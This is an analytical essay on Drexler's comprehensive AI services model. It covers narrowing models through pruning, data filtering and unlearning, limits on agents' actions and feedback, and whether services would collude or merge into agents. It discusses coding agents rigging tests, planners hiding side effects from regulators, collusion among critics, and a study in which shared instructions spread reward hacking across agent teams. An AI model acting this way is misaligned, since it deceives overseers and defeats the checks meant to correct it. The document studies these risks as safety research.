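### When spare abilities disappear

The claim about optimization holds only if spare capacity carries a penalty, and ordinary fine-tuning often has none. When a developer fine-tunes a language model for programming, the model keeps all its parameters and costs the same to run whether or not some of them store Roman history. Removing the history would take extra work and save nothing unless the model also became smaller. Drexler points out that developers can keep a system narrow by setting the penalty above the real price of computing, but they have to choose to do so.

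The unneeded abilities must also be separable from the needed ones. A car designer can leave out the passenger seats without weakening the engine, but knowledge is harder to divide. Drexler himself argues elsewhere in his report that extensive knowledge of the world can improve translation, so a developer who cared only about translation quality would keep much of that knowledge.

A more serious difficulty is that optimization removes only what doesn't help the score, and a successful cross-domain strategy helps it. Layzell's evolved circuits had just ten transistors, which left little room for spare abilities, yet some circuits picked up radio waves because doing so scored well. Drexler's penalty for side effects would discourage such strategies, but developers can penalize only effects they can foresee or detect. He suggests training other systems to predict what people would approve of,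 which could flag some of the effects that developers miss.

### Narrow skills that need broad training

Experiments by Michaud and colleagues bear on both the penalty and the separation of skills. In their artificial task, each string of 0s and 1s begins with four control bits that specify which skills the network must use, followed by 64 task bits. Each simple skill is to work out whether a particular group of four task bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. When all four control bits are on, the network must do this for the 16 bits of all four groups combined.

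This combined skill is hard to learn directly because partial progress doesn't improve accuracy. A network that has identified 15 of the 16 bits still does no better than guessing, since the last bit can reverse the answer. There are nearly 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. A network that has learned the four simple skills only has to combine their answers. This probably explains why networks learned the combined skill only when their training data included the simple ones. Those that succeeded typically did so within 200 million examples.

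The extra training in this experiment covered only parts of the target skill, so the experiment doesn't show that a programming model needs to know about cooking. But a practical system can run into a similar problem. In *Exclusive Unlearning*, Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) wanted language models that could answer questions in only one field. When they trained a network with random starting parameters on only that field's questions and answers, it never learned to write basic language and scored close to zero. It needed broad training first, which gives a model other abilities that the developer then has to remove.

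### Cutting away the rest

Michaud and colleagues tried to remove unwanted skills by pruning, which means deleting parts of a network. They trained small networks on two families of skills, each with three simple skills and their combination, and tried to keep one combined skill while deleting the other. They switched off each neuron in turn, measured how much the error on the wanted skill changed, and deleted the neurons with the smallest effect. Even when they deleted as many neurons as they could without losing the wanted skill, a little more training often recovered some of the unwanted one. The two skills shared neurons, and how much they shared varied with the random starting parameters.

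They then added the kind of penalty that Drexler's argument requires. They trained the network further on the wanted skill, this time minimizing

$$L+\lambda\sum_{g}\sqrt{\sum_{i\in g}\theta_i^2}$$

Here $L$ is the error on the wanted skill, each group $g$ contains the parameters attached to one neuron, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on them. The square root measures the overall size of a neuron's connections. With $\lambda = 0.001$, a neuron with connections of size 2 adds 0.002 to the total. Roughly, training will shrink those connections toward zero unless losing the neuron would raise the error by more than 0.002. After 10,000 steps with this value of $\lambda$, Michaud and colleagues could delete more neurons than before without losing the wanted skill, and they could no longer recover the unwanted one.

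This supports Drexler's mechanism, since the network lost the unwanted skill only when keeping it carried a disadvantage. However, the network was tiny and the task was artificial.

The experiments on more realistic networks are less informative. Michaud and colleagues pruned a network of 2,400 hidden neurons to recognize only even handwritten digits. The network could keep 97 per cent accuracy with fewer than 25 neurons, which other methods couldn't do consistently. They also pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to specialize in Python. Pruning followed by more training needed less data than training a small model from scratch. It also beat distillation, in which a new network learns to copy a larger one's outputs.

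But deleting parts of the language model at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least important for Python. If the model had separate parts for Python and for everything else, choosing which parts to delete should have worked better. Michaud and colleagues also didn't test what the pruned models could still do outside their tasks. They found good ways to make a specialist smaller, but a smaller system may still have some of its old abilities.

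### Keeping knowledge out

Developers can also leave unwanted information out of the training data, so that it doesn't have to be cut from the model later. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons, using models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on 550 billion tokens of text. The stricter filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words, or 8 to 9 per cent of the documents. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions about the subject when they couldn't compare possible answers, and showed no loss in unrelated subjects.

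The gap in the models' knowledge was also hard to fill by retraining. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, the filtered models resisted relearning it for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

However, the knowledge was missing only from the models' parameters. The filtered models did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer. A separate safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of such text prevented this, but no tested defence withstood retraining combined with a helpful passage. Drexler's rule about missing information accounts for this. It requires the information to be absent during use as well as training, so a specialist that can search the web doesn't meet it.

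Developers can filter individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical tokens, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than a model trained on unfiltered data with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents was equivalent to only about a 30-fold reduction in computing power, and both methods worked better on larger models. The models trained on token-filtered text scored near chance on two medical exams and slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology, but matched them in other subjects.

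A company that wants several specialists would have to repeat such training for each one. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that replaced five training runs with one. The researchers gave a model a small extra module for each sensitive field, including virology and cybersecurity, and directed much of what the model learned from that field's text into the module. Deleting the module left a model much like one that had never seen the text. The removal became more effective as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

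How much knowledge deleting a field's module removes depends on what the field shares with the rest of the data. In a test on children's stories, Roland and colleagues deleted the module for stories about deadlines. The model still did as well on such stories as an ordinary model does 61 per cent of the way through training. Leaving the stories out of the data gave a similar figure, 65 per cent, presumably because other stories teach most of the same language.

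Filters also miss some of the text they are meant to remove. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved part of a network for biology, trained the network on Wikipedia, and then deleted that part. Their method handled labelling mistakes better than filtering did, because text on the unwanted subject mostly changed the reserved part even when it was unlabelled. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 6 per cent.

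### Making a model forget

All these methods have to begin before or during pretraining, but most companies that build a specialist start with a model someone else has already trained. They can try unlearning, which trains a model to lose something it has learned. Most unlearning methods need examples of what to forget, but Sasaki and colleagues specified only what to keep. They had each model generate varied text, then trained it to treat every possible next token in that text as equally likely, so that its predictions became useless. At the same time, they trained it normally on questions about medicine or maths.

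A 7-billion-parameter model that kept its medical knowledge went from solving 71 per cent of a set of school maths problems to less than 1 per cent. On easy science questions with four possible answers, its score fell from 76 to 48 per cent, still well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Many of the general questions that such models could still handle were about health or biology, so there was no sharp boundary between what they kept and what they lost.

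The method also made the model much harder to misuse. Before any medical training, disguised harmful requests got past its safeguards 29 per cent of the time. Specializing the model through ordinary fine-tuning on medicine raised this to 46 per cent, while the unlearning method reduced it to 0.3 per cent. But the unlearning method had suppressed the harmful abilities without erasing them, and when Sasaki and colleagues then fine-tuned one of their models on just 400 general instructions, the success rate rose to about 40 per cent.

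In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed that a network can behave perfectly in tests and still have a suppressed ability. They trained one network on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual network to copy the English-only one until their outputs were practically identical, even on Korean text. When they trained both networks on Korean again, the bilingual one learned it much faster. A new network that had learned to copy the same outputs was about as slow to learn Korean as the English-only network.

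Distilling a model into a fresh network can therefore prevent a suppressed ability from carrying over. Lee and colleagues confirmed this by applying ordinary unlearning methods to a model and then distilling the result. They also found a less compute-intensive version, which partly scrambles the old network's parameters and then repairs the damage by distillation. At its strongest setting, this version produced a model that resisted retraining as well as one trained on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80 per cent of the computing power needed to train on that data.

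Without such a step, unlearning is much easier to reverse than methods that act during pretraining. In Shilov and colleagues' experiment, retraining on 13 million tokens of biology undid a leading unlearning method, while it took 92 million to undo their own method and 85 to 92 million to undo filtering. Rathi and Radford likewise found that their token filter withstood 13 times as much retraining as unlearning did.

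All of these methods work best on knowledge the specialist doesn't need. They are therefore useful for preventing a medical model from helping to build a weapon, but less useful against cross-domain strategies, which often rely on the same knowledge as the task. A coding agent has to understand files, tests and permissions to do its job, and it would need little else to tamper with a test. Filtering out that knowledge would leave it unable to program well.

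### Limits on actions, feedback and time

Developers can also restrict what a system does, whatever it knows, as AlphaZero's designers did by allowing only legal moves. Software agents need more freedom, but their owners can follow the security principle of least privilege, which Roland and colleagues cite, and allow only the access a task requires. If a coding agent can't edit the tests, it can't pass by rewriting them. It could still write a program that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers, because that takes only ordinary programming.

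An action can also have effects that the system's designers didn't expect. For example, the five-in-a-row program crashed its opponents by naming a distant square. For systems that use many other services, Drexler suggests monitoring which ones they use. A system that organizes food production has good reason to use services for preparing and delivering food, but if it used one for making nerve poisons, its owners should find out why.

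Limiting a system's feedback removes the reward for some strategies. Drexler argues that a system optimized for the results of its advice will tend to manipulate its clients' decisions. Suppose a sound proposal is worth 10 points if adopted and has a 20 per cent chance of adoption, while a weaker one is worth 6 points but comes with a sales pitch that raises its chance to 80 per cent. If the system is scored on average results, the weaker proposal wins by 4.8 points to 2. If it is scored only on how well a proposal works once adopted, the sound one wins by 10 to 6, and the pitch makes no difference. Drexler concedes that competition may still favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing.

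Such a rule has to cover every process that selects among systems, including outer loops. In Krueger and colleagues' work, an outer loop led short-sighted learners to act as if the future mattered.

Short runs leave less time for strategies with many steps, especially if nothing carries over from one run to the next. Drexler notes that developers can keep a digital system's memory of a single task separate from its long-term learning, and they can restart the system from the same saved state each time. But a coding agent may leave notes in the files it works on and may read them on its next run.

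Even if each run is short, a trick can still turn up often when there are enough runs. If it appears in one run out of 10,000, a company that runs the system 50,000 times a day should expect about five cases a day.

### Four systems compared

The table applies the four conditions for a cross-domain strategy (outputs, score, information, and search or reasoning) to four systems.

| System | Outputs | Score | Information | Search or reasoning | What blocks the strategy |
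|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine such as AlphaZero | Legal moves only | A bribed opponent would raise it | The game only | Considers only legal moves | Outputs, information and search |
| Image classifier with ordinary training | Labels that people may act on | Counts errors on the current images | Images only | Adjusts to the current images | Score, information and search |
| Recommender scored on long-term engagement | Posts that can change people | Rises if users become easier to please | Users' past behaviour | Trial and error with many users | Nothing dependable for influencing users; outputs for most other strategies |
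| Coding agent built on a language model | Commands and changes to files | Rises if tampering makes a test pass | Broad knowledge and the files themselves | Can reason its way to a plan | Nothing inside the system; only limits set from outside |

The chess engine is the safest of the four because the limit on its outputs would hold even if its other limits failed. For example, it couldn't bribe anyone even if its developers gave it information about its opponents.

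The classifier is less securely confined to its task, because an outer loop like the one in Armstrong's melanoma example could reward it for influencing the programmers' choice of data.

Scoring the recommender only on immediate clicks would remove much of its incentive to change people, though Krueger and colleagues' results suggest that some might remain. Its available strategies are also fairly limited, since it can influence users through the posts it selects but can't hire someone or rent a computer.

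The coding agent can meet all four conditions even if its owner wants it only to fix bugs. The owner therefore has to rely on permissions, monitoring and tests that are hard to cheat.

### Harm without leaving the task

A system can stay within its field and still do harm. A classifier that misses a melanoma may lead to a patient's death without using any strategy. The controller that strained a fusion reactor was performing the task it was trained for.

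People can also use a narrow system to do harm on purpose. Drexler warns that AI services could give bad actors more power and speed up the development of seductive and addictive products. Limiting a system to one field doesn't prevent misuse when the field itself is dangerous. Roland and colleagues point out that the knowledge needed to make vaccines overlaps with the knowledge needed to make biological weapons, so a system that knew only virology would still have the dangerous knowledge. Their modules would let a company turn on virology knowledge for laboratories it trusts and leave it off for everyone else.

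## Can general capability be built safely from many narrow services?

A system that stays within one task is of limited use on its own, since most large jobs combine many tasks. Drexler's model of comprehensive AI services (CAIS) would handle such jobs with a large collection of systems instead of one that can do everything. In this model, a service delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Translating a document and planning a car's route are both services. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* compares the idea with how engineers built separate machines, such as the car, the crane and the gun, for the running, lifting and fighting that a person does with one body.

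### How services would build more services

The collection can be general because building a new service is itself a task. An AI researcher who wants a system to solve a problem chooses a range of possible designs, defines a measure of success and runs an optimizer to find a design that scores well. Software already did parts of this work when Drexler wrote. In 2017, researchers used reinforcement learning to discover better network designs and training algorithms, although people still had to decide what the software should search through.

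Drexler expects software to take over the remaining steps gradually. Customers could then ask for a service that doesn't exist yet, and existing services would work out what the customers wanted, then build and test the new service. He considers such a collection generally intelligent. The "comprehensive" in CAIS therefore corresponds to the "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for a single system that can do almost any mental task.

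Better components could improve the development services, which could then produce still better components, without any system having to rewrite itself. A translation service, for example, would not contain the tools that built it, and it would stay the same until its developers tested and released a new version. Drexler had changed his nanotechnology proposals in a similar way. He first described tiny machines that copy themselves, and later recommended factories in which no single machine could copy itself.

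Separating development from use also has a practical advantage, which Drexler illustrates with self-driving cars. Suppose one car would encounter a hazard only once in 100 years. A fleet of 100,000 cars would encounter it about 1,000 times a year. The manufacturer can collect those cases, train a better driving system and send it to every car, so no car has to learn from its own experience.

### Why the collection need not act as one agent

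Drexler thinks the case is extraordinarily weak for assuming, as many people who write about AI risk have, that a group of very capable systems would in effect be a single agent with a single goal. Even if every service maximizes a consistent score, the group as a whole may not.

A standard example from voting theory shows why. Three services choose among designs A, B and C by majority vote. One ranks them A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No score can put A above B, B above C and C above A, so the group isn't maximizing any score.

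The example proves only that a group need not behave like an agent. Many companies pursue profit for decades even though they consist of people with different aims. Drexler accepts that societies and organizations can be drawn towards goals such as gaining resources.

### Dividing up the work on a vaccine

Drexler applies the model to medical research in answer to a worry raised by Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher. A superintelligent system told to cure cancer, Soares wrote, might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. Drexler replies that nobody needs to give the whole job to one system. He also describes how services could divide up an engineering design, from the first conversation with a client to the finished proposal. Work on a vaccine could follow the same pattern:

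| Task | What the service receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on the aim | Requests from health officials | A plain description of who needs protection, and from what |
| Writing the specification | The plain description | Measurable requirements, such as dose and shelf life |
| Designing candidates | The requirements and data on the virus | Possible vaccines |
| Scoring candidates | Possible vaccines | A ranked list, based on simulations |
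| Running laboratory tests | The best candidates | Results and an analysis |
| Criticizing | Any proposal from the other services | Errors, risks and objections |
| Planning trials | Laboratory results | Several options, with their costs and risks |

People would choose among the trial options, and regulators, doctors and patients would have a say before anyone received a dose. Drexler treats this oversight as part of the task, since the law requires it. Other services could predict which parts of a plan people would object to.

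Dividing the work among narrow services removes most opportunities for a cross-domain strategy. The design service returns descriptions of molecules and is scored against the requirements, so it has no way to kidnap anyone, and doing so wouldn't raise its score. The trial planner has more opportunity because it needs information about hospitals, volunteers and regulators, and it produces a plan for other people and systems to carry out.

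### Knowing a lot and doing little

A narrow service can have broad knowledge. Drexler regards limiting a system's knowledge as one way to keep it within its task, but he argues that training it for a bounded task can be enough. His main example is a translation system, which needs knowledge of sport, chemistry, cultural references and human motives. Developers have good reason to add more, but the system still only turns one piece of text into another.

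Google trained a single network to translate 12 pairs of languages. By the time Drexler wrote, researchers had found that sentences with the same meaning in different languages produced similar activity inside such networks. The networks seemed to represent meaning to some extent, but this didn't lead them to do anything except translate. The training examples and the score defined the task well enough that nobody had to write a formal definition of translation.

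Translation is a favourable example, however. Broad knowledge can supply two of the four conditions for a cross-domain strategy, the information and the means to find the strategy, so the other two, the outputs and the score, have to be limited. In translation, both are tightly limited, because slanting a text to influence its reader makes it a worse translation. Drexler leaves open how many other tasks are like this. He warns that the same understanding of the world could create enormous risks if autonomous corporations used it to maximize profit without limits.

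### Would the services conspire?

Several services in the vaccine project are meant to look for flaws in the others' work. This protects people only if they actually do so, and some AI safety researchers have worried that very capable systems would instead cooperate to deceive their users.

Drexler answers that collusion is fragile. It gets harder as systems become more numerous and varied, deal with one another less often and see less of what the others do, especially if a single refusal would expose the plan. Developers have reasons besides preventing collusion to set systems up this way, since competing proposals and varied critics catch more mistakes. They can also run each system without any memory of earlier problems.

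Suppose each of five critics has an 80 per cent chance of catching a deceptive proposal. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is $0.2^5$, or about 1 in 3,000. If they all miss the same proposals, the chance is 1 in 5, the same as with one critic.

Drexler also considers a more extreme possibility, in which superintelligent systems work out that others like them exist and cooperate without communicating. He replies that systems capable of this would also work out that some of the others were rivals and judges with different knowledge, so deception would be risky. His reply is convincing only if the systems actually differ from one another.

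### Drexler's own list of risks

Drexler does not present CAIS as safe in itself. Anyone with access to services that can build almost anything could ask them to build a dangerous agent that modifies itself and pursues open-ended goals. Apart from misuse and addictive products, he expects services to disrupt employment, privacy and military security even when nobody intends harm. He also warns that connected services might start to behave like an agent that nobody designed. He writes that this possibility needs further study because there is no clear line between agents and other systems.

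Drexler's main defence against dangerous agents is that people would already have superintelligent security services when the first one appeared. In an online discussion of his report, the computer scientist Wei Dai asked how people would have time to prepare, since someone could assemble an agent from the services as soon as they were good enough. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, suggested that Drexler wouldn't expect such an agent to be much more capable than the services themselves. Dai answered that the special defences Drexler describes at length would then be unnecessary. Drexler writes in the report that AGI agents, unlike CAIS, would require conceptual breakthroughs. If that were true, it would delay the agents' arrival.

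### Would the services merge into one agent?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed the model with Drexler and argued in 2019 that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent.

Ngo doubts that many complex tasks divide neatly. While writing his assessment of Drexler's ideas, he had to keep an overall impression of them in mind and revise it as he went. He couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. People also use much the same mental abilities for most tasks, so if many services needed those abilities, building one system with all of them might be more efficient.

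He also expects pressure to remove people from the process. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI system's advice, the company has little reason to keep paying the executive. It might then connect its AI services to an AI manager with a goal such as maximizing shareholder value. That manager would need broad knowledge, long-term plans and authority over the other services, and would closely resemble the agent that CAIS was supposed to make unnecessary. Drexler agrees that an unbounded goal like this would be dangerous.

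Defenders of CAIS reply that bounded services could also share the manager's work. Keeping people in charge may be only a small disadvantage if the services do most of the analysis and a person only checks the result, as drivers do when they follow a navigation app but ignore its instruction to turn into a closed road. Drexler adds that a system able to make excellent strategic decisions could instead offer people excellent options to choose from. Military defence and financial trading may need faster reactions than people can manage, but most long-term plans can wait for a person to decide.

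Building general capability from narrow services therefore depends heavily on how well the job divides. A vaccine project produces things one service can pass to the next, such as a specification, a molecule or a set of results. Forming a judgement about a difficult idea produces nothing so clear until the end. Even Ngo thought a superintelligent collection of services would be much less likely to cause a catastrophe than a single open-ended agent, but he was less confident that people would stop at building the collection.

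### Would agents win the competition?

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agent AIs will outcompete tool AIs because they are both more useful and more intelligent. A tool AI only provides information and leaves people to act on it, while an agent AI acts for itself.

The economic part of the argument concerns delays. If human checks take up half the time needed for each decision, making everything else instantaneous only doubles the speed. Checking also takes up a larger share of the time as AI improves. Suppose a project takes 300 days, ten of them for human review. Removing the review would save about 3 per cent of the time. If better services cut the other 290 days to 29, removing it would save about a quarter.

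People may also stop adding anything useful. In advanced chess, people compete with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. Later, players mainly chose among the programs' suggestions. According to Branwen, by around 2007, human mistakes, some as simple as clicking the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

The argument about intelligence is that a system learns better if it can act. It can choose which data to study, how long to think about a problem and which experiment to run next. For example, a vaccine designer that chooses its next laboratory test can concentrate on the candidates it is least sure about, which it couldn't do if it received results in a fixed order. Branwen also offers a simple proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, since an agent can always choose only to answer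 questions. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. The proof also leaves out the harm the agent's mistakes could cause.

Branwen has a strong argument against a policy of building only tools, but CAIS doesn't depend on that policy. An agent that chooses experiments for one vaccine, with a fixed budget and deadline, is still a service. Competition would undermine Drexler's case only if it favoured agents with open-ended goals. Most of Branwen's examples of what customers want are bounded, such as finding a particular photo or getting to a destination. The clearest exception is a machine that keeps making money, which plenty of customers would want.

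### When the plan contains the strategy

The trial planner raises a harder problem for CAIS because it could return a cross-domain strategy while only writing plans. *Tools want to become agents* describes one way this could happen. Someone asks a planning tool for the best way to reach a goal with the available resources. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be smarter than anyone on the staff, so the best plan may be to let the tool act as an agent.

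Dai pressed a similar point in his discussion with Shah. He asked why a bounded service's plan to cure cancer couldn't involve deceiving the people who might stop it, or even human extinction. Shah accepted that it could, but he thought the deception would be a step in the plan rather than a goal of the service. He suspected that this made the danger easier to deal with, since people could read the plan and ask for one that interpreted their request sensibly, but he admitted that he couldn't fully explain why. Dai pointed out that someone in a hurry might have the planner write for machines rather than people. Both agreed that the question was crucial to Drexler's case.

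A bounded goal isn't enough to make a planner safe. Suppose a planner must choose between an open vaccine trial, with a 70 per cent chance of leading to approval within two years, and one that hides a side effect from the regulator, with an 85 per cent chance. If the planner is scored on the chance of approval, we should expect it to choose the second, even if it has no memory, switches off a minute later and gains nothing from the vaccine. It doesn't need to act over those two years itself, because others would carry out the plan.

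Drexler suggests scoring advice only by how well it would work if people followed it. This stops the planner from manipulating its client, but not from recommending that the client manipulate someone else. To change the choice in this example, the score must penalize deception by more than 15 percentage points, and some other service must recognize the deception. The planner's safety therefore depends on the critics and the predictions of human approval. Writing the plan down before anyone acts on it gives them a chance to catch the problem.

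### Measurable goals and long tasks

A collection of services could also do harm slowly, without any single bad plan. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in *What failure looks like* that machine learning will make us better at getting what we can measure, which may not be what we want. A police force, for example, might use it to reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints. He thought this could lead to a "slow-rolling catastrophe".

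Ngo at first read this as a warning about narrow systems that aren't agents. He doubted that such systems could suppress complaints for years while people tried to expose the suppression, because that takes general reasoning and long-term planning. It is also hard to train a narrow system on a result such as whether a kind of extortion will lead to an arrest months later. Ngo argued that a system general enough to overcome these difficulties should also be able to learn goals that are vaguer and better than the measurable ones.

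Christiano replied that he hadn't meant to distinguish narrow systems from general ones, or agents from tools. The systems in his story would understand what they were doing, but people would choose them by trial and error, judging their results without understanding how they worked. Ngo then stopped fully endorsing his original reading and removed the section from another version of his essay.

They still disagreed about what happens when a system trained on short tasks moves on to long ones. Developers can easily score an hour's work, but not ten years' work. Ngo expected a system trained on a wide range of instructions to keep following instructions over longer periods. Christiano thought it might just as naturally learn to do whatever the person giving the instructions would rate highly. These two behaviors differ when the person is easy to fool. Christiano considered how such a system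 would generalize a wide-open empirical question.

The same question applies to CAIS if services trained on short tasks work together on a project that lasts for years. Christiano also discussed Facebook's newsfeed, which Ngo had suggested weakly steers the world towards political polarization. Christiano replied that it does so in roughly the sense that a toaster steers the world towards more toast. He thought A/B testing, in which a company compares versions of a product to see which does better, was much closer to real steering. Tests that covered more users and longer periods would push the world towards whatever the company measured. A company that kept whichever combinations of services earned the most each year would likewise be running an outer loop, even if no individual service pursued long-term goals.

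### How the forecast has fared

Drexler published his report in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's first paper on the language model GPT-2. In 2023 he concluded that his general account still fitted well, although language models were unlike anything he had expected. He had imagined specialized systems providing specialized services. Instead, a single model could translate, summarize, write code and answer medical questions, and developers could adapt it to one role with a prompt or a little further training.

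He also conceded that general agents now looked easier to build than he had thought, which weakens his case that there would be time to prepare for them. He had argued that a single general system would be needlessly complicated, and he accepted that this argument was now much weaker. But he still knew of no persuasive case for giving every task to one powerful agent.

Some older evidence favours narrow systems. *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* points out that AI had met several of its grand challenges, including chess, with systems far less general than people had expected to need. More recent events have favoured general models, with specialists built on top of them. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that companies are making these models into agents because users want agents.

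In biology, developers are building specialized models while general models also take on specialist work. In 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research that can use more than 50 scientific tools and data sources. According to heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*, it did better than the general model GPT-5.4 on six of 11 tasks testing skills such as reviewing papers and designing experiments, so specialization helped with only about half of them. By June, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) had found that a newer general model could carry out protein design workflows and reproduce published AI tools for biology. Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities* reported that OpenAI later presented GPT-6 Astra, another general model, as a major advance for "scientific discovery, mathematics, and health".

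A company could now use the same general model for nearly every task in the vaccine table. It could still give each copy separate instructions, information and permissions, and check what passes between them. But it would lose the protection that came from each service's ignorance of other fields. A general model designing molecules could produce a plan to mislead a regulator, which a service with knowledge only of molecules could not do.

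### Cheating with a common cause

Copies of one model also share a training history, and Drexler thought similarity was one of the conditions that would make collusion easier. Sumer Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether cheating arises on its own in teams of AI agents. The agents received programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test. The agents were told not to write code just to pass the faulty test, and those that did so counted as cheating.

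Seven per cent of agents working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of four or 16 that shared a file listing the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether it had been accepted. In the first round, when the file was still empty and agents had nobody to copy, 133 of 408 cheated, or 33 per cent.

A further experiment traced the cheating to a sentence telling teams that their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When single agents saw that sentence and an empty file, 30 of 68 cheated. The sentence didn't permit cheating, but it seems to have been enough to make many agents treat passing the tests as the real aim. A company that put a similar line in the instructions for all its services could make many of them cheat at once, even if the services had no contact with each other.

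These figures give a rough idea of how much protection a group could lose. Suppose five agents work separately, and each has a 7 per cent chance of cheating. If they act independently, the chance that all five cheat is

$$0.07^5 \approx 0.0000017$$

or about 1 in 600,000. If all five receive the sentence about acceptance, and each then cheats as often as the single agents who saw it, the chance becomes

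$$\left(\frac{30}{68}\right)^5 \approx 0.017$$

or about 1 in 60. Vaid's agents were solving problems, not checking one another's work. Critics with a different job might be harder to influence, so the calculation shows what could go wrong more than how often it would.

This differs from the collusion that Drexler argued against, in which conspirators share an aim and have to rely on one another to keep it secret, so a single defector can ruin the plan. In these experiments, one sentence could lead each agent to cheat separately, without a common plan, so an agent that refused would not have stopped the others.

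A mistake in training a shared base model can also affect every service built from it. If developers accidentally reward cheating before they make the specialized copies, all the copies may start with a tendency to cheat, and perhaps with some of the wider misconduct seen in emergent misalignment. Five critics made from that model would be much less useful than five whose mistakes were independent.

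Companies can restore some independence by building critics from different base models and by not letting them see one another's verdicts. Giving copies of one model different prompts is cheaper but probably less effective, because the copies still share the same training. Isolation also makes it harder for services to work together. A vaccine designer, for example, needs to know which earlier candidates passed their tests. And isolation doesn't protect against a misleading sentence in instructions that every service receives.
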